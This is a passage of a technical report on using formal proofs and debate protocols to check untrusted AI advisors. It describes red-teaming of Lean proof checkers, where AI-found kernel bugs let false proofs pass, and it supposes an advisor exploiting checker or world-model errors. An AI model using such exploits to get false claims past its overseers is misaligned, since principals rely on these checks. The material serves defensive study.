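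One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its machine code behaves like the C source. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One of them confused signed and unsigned numbers, so that −1 counted as greater than 0 or 1. Two further bugs occurred because the model of the PowerPC processor did not require a certain number to fit in 16 bits. The assembler, a separate tool that runs after CompCert, exposed the mistake by rejecting the oversized numbers.

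Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler they tested except CompCert. Most optimisation takes place in this part, and CompCert's is verified. They found no bugs in it after about six years of processor time. This is probably the best evidence that verified code has fewer defects, because all the compilers faced the same kind of test, and the test targeted the verified part.

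This evidence is limited because Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and because CompCert optimises less than its main competitors, which leaves fewer places for bugs to occur. After the bug reports, however, the CompCert developers extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs in the development version.

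Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ widely between compilers. Lean's checkers share more of their design, so they are more likely to share mistakes, and a principal gains less from running a second one than if the two were unrelated.

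### Verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

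| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects verified parts to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the theorem prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
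| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

A fault in IronFleet's build tool let any program pass verification, even one that asserted False, without any action by an attacker. The theorem prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries and crashed when it started, and the build tool stopped reading the output before it reached the message about the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to disable the protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification lacked this requirement but did not consider the omission a bug, because they understood the promised property differently.

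The bugs were concentrated in small pieces of code, typically a few hundred lines long, between the verified parts and everything else. Testing these pieces is therefore worthwhile, and the toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to do this detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

For background, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from one year of work on four widely used unverified systems. Twelve of the bugs, about 2%, were in the protocols, while 70% were in data storage and management tools. This suggests that a narrow proof may achieve little, since even a perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented only those twelve. They warn against comparing these counts with those from the verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and were examined differently. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed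 Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that formal verification should instead be compared with other methods given the same resources. This is a fair objection, and the study doesn't answer it.

### The HACMS helicopter

The American military research agency DARPA paid professional attackers to test verified software in vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used formal methods to rebuild software for a small quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and several ground vehicles. According to Fisher and colleagues, this Red Team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in flight.

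The programme's researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks to break in but could not.

In the next phase, the researchers installed seL4 on both aircraft to separate the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera software. They gave the Red Team full administrator access to the Linux side. After six weeks, the Red Team could not get out of it or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the flight controls continued to work normally.

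The attackers had full access to the design and source code both before and after the rebuild, which makes the comparison striking. But the rebuild added much more than proofs. The original quadcopter software had no security, so authentication and a safer language would have improved it considerably even without verification. The seL4 result is better evidence about the proofs, because seL4 was the barrier between the attackers and the controls. All the tests excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

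Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, credits the programme with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack. It also lists remaining weaknesses. Some were in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded from the start. Others arose because people who were not experts in the verification tools overestimated what the tools guaranteed.

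### Claims about the physical world

The Red Team also found specifications that did not match what people wanted. One of the aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its braking model was poor.

A vehicle can crash despite a valid safety proof if one of the proof's assumptions is false. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the model sets a at 8 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres, so a controller that brakes 30 metres before an obstacle provably avoids it. If a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle.

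*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes seeking such guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against expecting strong guarantees about the physical world from this approach. Dickson's reasons are that proofs are about symbols and that, for the most important dangers, such as those involving biology or human behaviour, nobody has accurate enough models or enough data to put into them.

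Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model, so a proof's dependence on one is not in itself an objection. The dispute is about whether good enough models are available for the cases that matter.

The braking example partly supports both sides. An inaccurate model can still be useful if its errors are on the safe side. An engineer who assumes only that the braking rate is at least 3 would make the vehicle start braking 67 metres before an obstacle, and the proof would then cover the wet road too. The remaining assumption is a single inequality that people can test, though they have to keep testing it because brakes wear out and some roads are icy. A claim such as "this new molecule will not harm anyone who takes it" has no comparable inequality to test.

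An untrusted advisor makes the problem harder. If it searches for a plan that is provably safe in the principal's model, it may find one that exploits an error in the model, just as a search for proofs that the checker accepts may find a defect in the checker. A model that is accurate in most situations gives little protection against this.

Later results have mainly reduced the human work needed to produce a proof. Verifying seL4 took experts years, whereas by 2026 AI agents could write and verify a compression library on their own. This makes the verifier in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues more practical, but it does not show that a world model is accurate. A principal who receives a proof about a physical system should therefore ask for a list of its physical assumptions and have someone other than the advisor test them.

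## Red-teaming proof checkers

Red-teaming a proof checker means trying to make it accept a statement that does not follow, so that its developers can fix any defects before someone exploits them. Attackers usually try to get the checker to accept a proof of False. A sound checker never does, so they can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked, and an AI system can make thousands of attempts without a person to judge them.

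### How people look for soundness bugs

The simplest method is to read the source code and look for bugs similar to past ones, because developers tend to repeat mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's developers corrected a faulty test in the kernel, but a copy of the old code remained in another file and they had to correct it separately. AI systems can do this too, as GPT-5.6 did for Trail of Bits. Trying to prove the code correct is a stricter kind of review, and it led Carneiro to the overflow bug.

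Testers can also give the kernel data that the rest of the system would never produce. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) presented an apparent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that contained a number stored in an invalid form. This number made the kernel's fast arithmetic evaluate two contradictory comparisons as true. The proof's list of axioms contained nothing suspicious, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof. Comparator writes a submission out as text and reads it back in, which replaced the invalid number with an ordinary one. The proof did not work with the ordinary number, so Comparator rejected it. SafeVerify's author published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

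In the same discussion, SafeVerify's author suggested that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic should either make that arithmetic robust or leave such calculations to the compiler. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that arithmetic was not the issue, because the kernel assumes that Lean's own constructors built every object it receives, and checking this each time the kernel follows a pointer would be hopeless. SafeVerify's author largely agreed. A principal should therefore treat a kernel as sound only for well-formed input, and use a separate tool to make sure the input is well formed.

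A third method is to run the same proof through several checkers and look for different verdicts, much as Csmith was used to test C compilers. A Lean talk from June 2026 gives this as a benefit of independent kernels, since a disagreement can expose a bug that neither kernel would reveal alone. But a disagreement does not always mean there is a bug, because Lean's developers allow checkers to either accept or reject some unusual inputs. The method also misses any mistake that all the checkers share.

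In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, try to derive False in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean: the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in the official kernel. These counts are not a fair ranking of the systems, because the Rocq runs had better hints from experts, and a good hint can save an agent most of the search. A proof of False in the official kernel followed soon after.

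### Lean from July to September 2026

Between July and September, people working with newer models found several ways to make Lean's official kernel accept False. These four bugs are the best documented:

| Bug | What the official kernel failed to check | Other checkers | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14484 | variables in opaque definitions | the bug did not affect Comparator users | released July 22 |
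| 14576 | type parameters that the type's constructors never mention | nanoda did not share the bug, but a week-old version accepted the proof through another one; Lean4Lean shared the bug | one hour after the report; released July 28 |
| 14806 | whether the two parts of a generated induction rule agree | nanoda rejected both known exploits | released August 21 |
| 14807 | whether an object is a proof, when its type is unclear | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not have the bug | released August 21 |

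The first two bugs are identified by the numbers of their reports, and the other two by the numbers of their fixes. The one-hour figure for 14576 comes from de Moura's postmortem. Lean's release notes do not give the time from report to fix for the other three, so one hour may not be typical.

Patrick Hulin found bug 14484 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A formal proof can use a variable only where something has introduced it, as "for all x" introduces x. Lean's kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. According to Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such programs already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

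Bug 14576 was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug on July 28.

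The defect was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, whose definitions use the new type inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for these definitions. If the constructors never mentioned a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type without first checking it. Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

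Nanoda did check those parameters, but the week-old version that accepted Kumar's proof had a bug of its own. It did not verify the type named in an expression that extracted one component of a structured object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar's proof used both defects, since the old nanoda wrongly accepted the part that the official kernel never inspected.

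De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. If the model did use the report, attackers could also learn from a public fix how to fool anyone who has not yet updated. The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and its maintainers track nanoda's changes daily. This shortens the period of exposure, but it also means trusting whoever can change nanoda's code.

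Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found six more programming mistakes. Lean (2026) classifies three of them as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. Only one of the six affected Comparator users, and nanoda caught all six.

Selsam also reported 14806 and 14807, which he found with OpenAI's internal models. In 14806, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and chained these results. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them. That conclusion is correct, but a direct comparison of a and c could still fail because the kernel's test does not recognise every equality. The result of checking whether a equals c could therefore change during a run. An attacker could use this to make one part of the induction rule that the kernel generated for a new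 type disagree with another, and then derive False.

This bug shows why a proof about a function should cover every property that other code relies on. Carneiro's specification for the comparison function requires that two expressions be equal whenever the function returns true. Chained results satisfy that requirement, but the kernel became unsound because the code for induction rules also assumed that the function would give the same answer every time.

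Bug 14807 involved Lean's rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so if two of them could yield different data, the kernel would have to treat that data as equal. The kernel skipped the rule when it could not determine whether an object was a proof, because its test returned "no" instead of rejecting the input. According to Lean (2026), nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False.

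Lean 4.34.0, released on September 14, includes these fixes and the fix for the reference-counting bug in Lean's runtime. Lean's developers note that all three ways to prove False need a deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten people who only check their own work. The developers also added checks aimed at whole classes of mistakes. The kernel now checks the induction rules it generates and refuses to compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB. Previously, a short proof could make it compute a number that took up many gigabytes.

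### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena turns bugs like these into a permanent test. It gives every checker the same 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases, and it counts right answers, wrong answers and declined tests separately. In late November 2026, 27 of its 36 checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine accepted between one and six. These are some of the results:

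| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | CPU time for Mathlib (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 |
| official 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 |
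| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 |
| evmlean | Solidity | 86 / 0 / 11 | 106 / 0 / 44 | – |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | – |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | – |

The declined column includes crashes and timeouts, and declined tests do not count as mistakes. Evmlean gave no wrong answers, but it failed to give a verdict on 55 of the 247 proofs that have a right answer. A checker that declined every test would also have no wrong answers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures and records them all as rejections, so some of nanoda's 97 correct rejections could be crashes. A crash still keeps a false proof out, but it is weaker evidence that nanoda has the relevant check.

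The Arena calculates times from the number of instructions a checker executes, assuming a fixed speed of six billion per second, rather than measuring how long a user waits. This makes results from different machines comparable but ignores parallel processing. With eight threads, con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

A perfect score mostly shows that a checker does not have the bugs the suite tests for, since anyone can download all 97 invalid proofs and fix a checker until it rejects them. A perfect score is still a useful minimum standard. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two of the invalid proofs.

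### Do independent checkers fail independently?

The usual argument for a second checker is that the failure rates multiply. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 2,000 invalid proofs, and their failures are independent, only one in four million should get past both.

This calculation is too optimistic even when nobody is attacking, because some proofs are harder to judge than others. Suppose that separate teams write checkers for the same logic, and let θ(x) be the chance that such a checker accepts the invalid proof x. Two teams' checkers both accept x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all invalid proofs, this gives:

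```
P(both accept) = average of θ²
               = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The product rule, which multiplies the two checkers' error rates, leaves out the variance in how likely a checker is to accept each invalid proof. That variance is zero only if all invalid proofs are equally hard to detect. For example, suppose that each checker has an independent 50% chance of accepting one invalid proof in 1,000 and always rejects the others. Each checker then wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 2,000, but both accept one in 4,000, a thousand times as many as the product rule predicts.

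The Arena's results fit this pattern. Six checkers, written in five languages, accept the same invalid proof, which tests an induction rule for a nested type. Two of the programs appear in two variants each, so it is fairer to count four programs than six. Each program accepts between two and four of the invalid proofs, counting only the stricter variant where there are two. If each program's mistakes fell on tests at random, the chance that all four would share one would be about 1 in 19,000. More likely, the rule is easy to get wrong in any language.

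The number of checkers also overstates how many independent checks a principal can get. About ten of the 36 appear to be variants of other entries. According to its developer in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, kiota is not a fork of nanoda. It also works out certain properties of types itself instead of trusting the exported file for them. This makes it more usefully independent than a different programming language would, because it removes an assumption that other checkers may share.

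Failure rates matter even less against an adversary, who needs only one input that every checker accepts. Bug 14807 made such an input possible for the official kernel and nanoda because both contained the same mistake. Bug 14576 shows that the checkers don't need to share a mistake. The official kernel did not read part of the proof, and Kumar's proof used that part to exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda. With a bug of this kind, the work of fooling all the checkers is roughly the sum of the work of finding an exploit for each, not the product.

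A second checker still helps, because the attacker has to find a second bug. Nanoda would have stopped all six mistakes that Selsam found in the first search and both exploits of bug 14806. When nanoda failed, Lean4Lean might have helped, since Lean's developers believe it does not have bug 14807. But Lean4Lean did have bug 14576, so a principal would have needed the current versions of both checkers.

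### More kernels or less in the kernel

The Collatz episode revived an old argument about kernels. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the size of Lean's kernel. Lean and Rocq build the machinery for recursive types and functions into the kernel. In set theory or the simpler logic of HOL Light, users instead derive these from a few basic principles. This takes a lot of work, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake leads to a failed proof rather than a contradiction.

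The bugs mostly support him. Bugs 14576, 14806 and 14807 all involve machinery for user-defined types that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. Bug 14484 is an exception, because even the smallest kernel has to keep track of variables. But the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked, so a fair comparison would require using the same models to search HOL Light with as much effort.

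Paulson is also unimpressed by independent checkers. He compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. On July 30 he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six of the mistakes that Selsam had found. Such a rejection is what matters to a principal deciding whether to accept a proof, although Paulson could still object that an AI found the bugs and nanoda only rejected the examples.

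De Moura's main argument is that the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own, isolated in its own process, which is possible because proofs exist as data. Some people had suggested restricting metaprogramming, the feature that lets Lean users write programs that build proofs, because the attack depended on it. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. Only an attacker whose program ran alongside the kernel could exploit bug 14484, so principals who checked an exported proof elsewhere were safe. An LCF-style system that keeps no proof object doesn't let principals recheck a proof this way.

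The best reply to de Moura is that every additional kernel must implement the same complicated logic, so its author is likely to make mistakes in the same places. The best reply to Paulson is that existing Lean proofs rely on the computations Lean's kernel performs, and moving all of them out of the kernel could break or slow down libraries with millions of lines.

Paulson seems right about where the bugs come from, and de Moura seems right about how to handle an untrusted advisor. A principal can have both a small kernel and exported proofs, and Lean is moving in that direction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and working on even simpler ones.

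### Verified kernels in Lean 4.35

De Moura's October 15 post also describes the biggest change since September. Lean 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels: nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. A new command, `lake check`, exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. In its strictest mode, it runs all four kernels and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, instead of silently giving a wrong answer as an ordinary build might.

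Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept False if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like those that caused the summer's bugs. The theorem does not require con-leche to match the official kernel exactly, and con-leche accepts several of the Arena's corner cases that the official kernel rejects. This is harmless as long as everything con-leche accepts is true in the model.

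The official kernel checked the consistency proof. This is a weak point if the principal does not trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the official kernel has had soundness bugs. A principal can rely less on the official kernel by rechecking the proof with other kernels and reading the theorem's statement.

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the reference-counter defect occurred. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that the Rust compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a false proof is very unlikely to pass both programs. The case for independence is stronger here than for two unverified kernels, because the proofs cover the shared algorithm and only the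 layers below it need to be independent. An error in the statement of the consistency theorem would still affect both programs.

Large proof libraries are becoming a problem for external checkers. De Moura mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current approach does not scale to that size. The Lean FRO is working on binary export formats and on rechecking only the parts that change. A binary format will need strict validation, because writing the proof out as plain text protected Comparator from Hanson's malformed number.

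### What the known bugs imply about the rest

Failed attacks provide evidence only about similar attacks. If n independent attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 independent attempts to derive False and none succeeds, its chance of success on the next attempt is probably below 0.03%. This bound applies only to the same agent with the same instructions, not to a stronger model or an expert with a better idea of where to look.

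Stérin's result shows how soon such evidence can be overturned. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* checks for a broken induction rule of the kind that 14806 allowed. The official kernel failed this test in version 4.28.0 and still failed it in 4.33.0, about five months later at roughly one release a month. The defect was therefore probably already there when Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing.

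Finding one bug in a checker suggests that the code has more, especially nearby, but doesn't show how many. A principal could estimate the total by giving two teams the same version of the checker and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds eight bugs, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so its six are probably about half of the total, which would be 12. Together the teams found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. The estimated total is likely to be too low, because a bug that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

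The record from the summer of 2026 does not allow this calculation. Developers fixed each bug soon after someone reported it, so later searches could not find it again. The small overlap between the searches is therefore weak evidence of how many bugs remain.

A principal can store an exported proof and recheck it whenever developers fix a bug in a checker or release a better one. If a later version rejects the proof, the principal can withdraw acceptance of the statement, but may not be able to undo a decision that relied on it. Before an irreversible decision, it is therefore worth running every available checker and giving other people time to attack the checkers.

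## Interaction protocols with proved soundness

When a principal questions an advisor instead of checking a complete proof, the guarantee is a probability, because the verifier picks its questions at random and may be unlucky. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, define an interactive proof by two conditions, with error probabilities c and s:

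```
Completeness   if the claim is true:    the honest prover convinces the

verifier with probability ≥ 1 − c
Soundness      if the claim is false:   every prover convinces the

verifier with probability ≤ s
```

The verifier must also run in time polynomial in the length of the claim, and s must be less than 1 − c.

Completeness only concerns a prover that follows the protocol, while soundness covers every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power. Soundness also holds for each false claim separately, because the only randomness is in the verifier's choices, which the prover cannot see in advance. An advisor that searches for the false claim most likely to pass still succeeds with probability at most s. If s is too high, the verifier can repeat the protocol with fresh random choices. With s = 1/2, twenty repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less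 than one in a million.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which dates from 1992, lets a verifier check a sum that has too many terms to add up. As a small example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap round to 0 at 101. The verifier must check a claimed value for the sum of g over all x and y in {0, 1}. The four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4.

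The prover first sums g over y only, leaving x as a variable X. Since g(X, 0) = X and g(X, 1) = 3X, an honest prover sends 4X. The verifier checks that the values of this message at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum, 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks a random number, called a challenge, say 5. At X = 5, the message equals 20, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.

The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20 and picks a second challenge, say 7, where the prover's polynomial equals 75. No variables are left, so the verifier computes g(5, 7) itself, also gets 75, and accepts.

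Now suppose that the prover claims the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because 0 + 4 is not 5, so it has to send a different line, such as 5X:

| Step | Honest prover, claim 4 | Cheating prover, claim 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 4X | 5X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Value at challenge 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Second message | 5 + 10Y | 5 + 15Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
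| Value at challenge 7 | 75 | 110, which is 9 modulo 101 |
| Verifier's own value of g(5, 7) | 75: accept | 75: reject |

The cheating prover passes every check except the last. If the first challenge had been 0, where 5X and 4X are equal, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have escaped detection by answering honestly from there on.

Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. So whatever false message the prover sends first, it has at most a 1/101 chance of having a true value to defend in the second round. Otherwise it must defend a false value, and its chance of succeeding is again at most 1/101. The prover's total chance of cheating successfully is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

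For a polynomial with n variables over a field F, Garvía Bosshard and colleagues prove that the error is at most n·deg/|F|, where deg is the total degree. The term 2xy has total degree 2, so their bound for the example is 4/101. They point out that the bound also holds if deg is the largest degree in any single variable, which gives 2/101. In practice, the verifier uses a much larger modulus. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the error in the example is less than one in 10¹⁸.

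The work the verifier avoids grows quickly with the number of variables. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the verifier reads only 30 short messages and evaluates g once. Many questions can be written as such sums. For example, replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x turns a logical formula into a polynomial whose sum counts the cases in which the formula is true. If the formula describes a flaw, the prover can show that none of a billion cases contains it by showing that the sum is zero. A more elaborate version of the method proves that one prover and many rounds are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

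### Claims that depend on human judgement

The last step of sum-check fails if g depends on human judgement. Suppose g(x, y) is 1 if a lawyer would object to a contract with its two options set to x and y. The lawyer can judge all four combinations of 0 and 1, but a contract with its options set to 5 and 7 means nothing. The verifier could calculate g(5, 7) from the lawyer's four answers, but with 30 options it would need about a billion answers, and the protocol would save no work.

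Complexity theorists treat a source of this kind as an oracle, which anyone can query but nobody can inspect. A result "relativises" if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that neither the PSPACE result nor the PCP theorem relativises. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode a proof so that a verifier can meaningfully check it by reading three randomly chosen bits.

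*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) credits Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with a proof that no single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. For example, suppose a computation asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A prover can reverse the result by lying about one answer, and a verifier that checks 1,000 answers at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding the lie.

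A second, competing prover solves this problem by pointing to the first prover's false answer, which the verifier can check with one question to the oracle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018. They showed that two competing provers let the verifier decide any problem in PSPACE, even with an oracle, but their honest prover might need unlimited computation.

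### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the verifier does far less. The provers are conventionally called Alice, who argues for an answer, and Bob, who disputes it.

The simplest version assumes the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including a prediction of each human judgement. Bob names one step as wrong. The verifier reads only that step and what it depends on, checks it with at most one query to the oracle, and rules in Alice's favour if the step is correct. If Alice's answer is right, she can write a transcript with no wrong step for Bob to name. If her answer is wrong, the transcript must contain a wrong step, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation.

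If the transcript is too long to store, Alice can instead state what the computer's memory should contain halfway through. Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half. This narrows a million-step computation to a single step in about 20 rounds.

Real people do not always give the same answer, so the main theorem covers an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. At each step of the computation:

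1. Alice states the probability p that the result is 1, given the results so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Their sum, wrapped round at 1, decides whether the result counts as 1 or 0. It is uniformly random if either of them chose honestly.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes p.
4. If Bob stops it, the verifier puts the same question to the oracle many times and compares the share of 1s with p. Alice wins if the two are close enough.

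If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human expert would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob disputes that probability, and the verifier sends the question to human raters. If about three quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins.

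The theorem requires the computation M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if every probability in the oracle's answers changes by less than some small amount δ, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than Kδ. Without such a condition, errors too small to detect at any single step could add up to a wrong verdict. The guarantee is:

```
if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3:
    an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does
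if M outputs 1 with probability below 1/3:
    an honest Bob limits Alice to probability 2/5, whatever Alice does
```

Repeating the debate widens the gap between 3/5 and 2/5. A majority vote over roughly 130 independent debates reduces the error to about 1%.

The number of oracle queries is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. A number that is "constant" in this sense can still be impractically large. The published protocol takes 192·d²·ln 100 samples, where d is 150K, so for K = 1 a disputed step needs about 20 million human judgements. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this considerably.

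The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the participants. Both provers must be able to predict human answers accurately. People must be able, at least in principle, to check the whole argument step by step, and Alice must be able to write it all out. When Alice is wrong, Bob must be honest. The human answers define what counts as correct, so the theorem does not cover mistakes that people make consistently.

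Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human queries for training. After training, the debate still runs but nobody asks a human. The principal trusts Alice's answer if Bob raises no objection, and so depends on Bob's training having worked.

### Machine-checked proofs of protocols

Google DeepMind published a Lean proof of the main theorem with the paper. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step. The main purpose of the formalisation was to learn Lean 4.

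The Lean code represents a computation with oracles as a value of type `Comp`. This value either returns a result, draws a random sample and continues, or queries an oracle and continues in one of two ways depending on the answer. It does not include the oracle itself, so an algorithm can get information about the oracle only by querying it. Each query is labeled with the player who made it, so the proof can count the verifier's queries separately from the provers'. A second type, `Prob`, represents probability distributions with finitely many outcomes.

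The protocol is only a few lines long. The function `alice` returns a probability, and `bob` accepts or rejects it. If `bob` accepts, the program draws the next bit with that probability. If `bob` rejects, the verifier, `vera`, returns the verdict.

The Lean theorem corresponds to the guarantee above, with thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 for the computation and 3/5 and 2/5 for the debate. Some of the protocol's constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the formalised ones when in doubt. According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version also defines the Lipschitz condition differently, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

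The formalisation focuses on correctness. It measures running time only by the number of oracle queries and leaves out memory use. It also leaves out the step in which Alice and Bob generate a random number together, because the Lean protocol takes its randomness from outside. A developer who builds the protocol with two language models would have to justify that step separately.

In the Lean proof, Alice and Bob are mathematical functions that follow the honest strategy exactly, and the judge is an oracle with fixed probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks or people. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't verify any program used to judge real debates.

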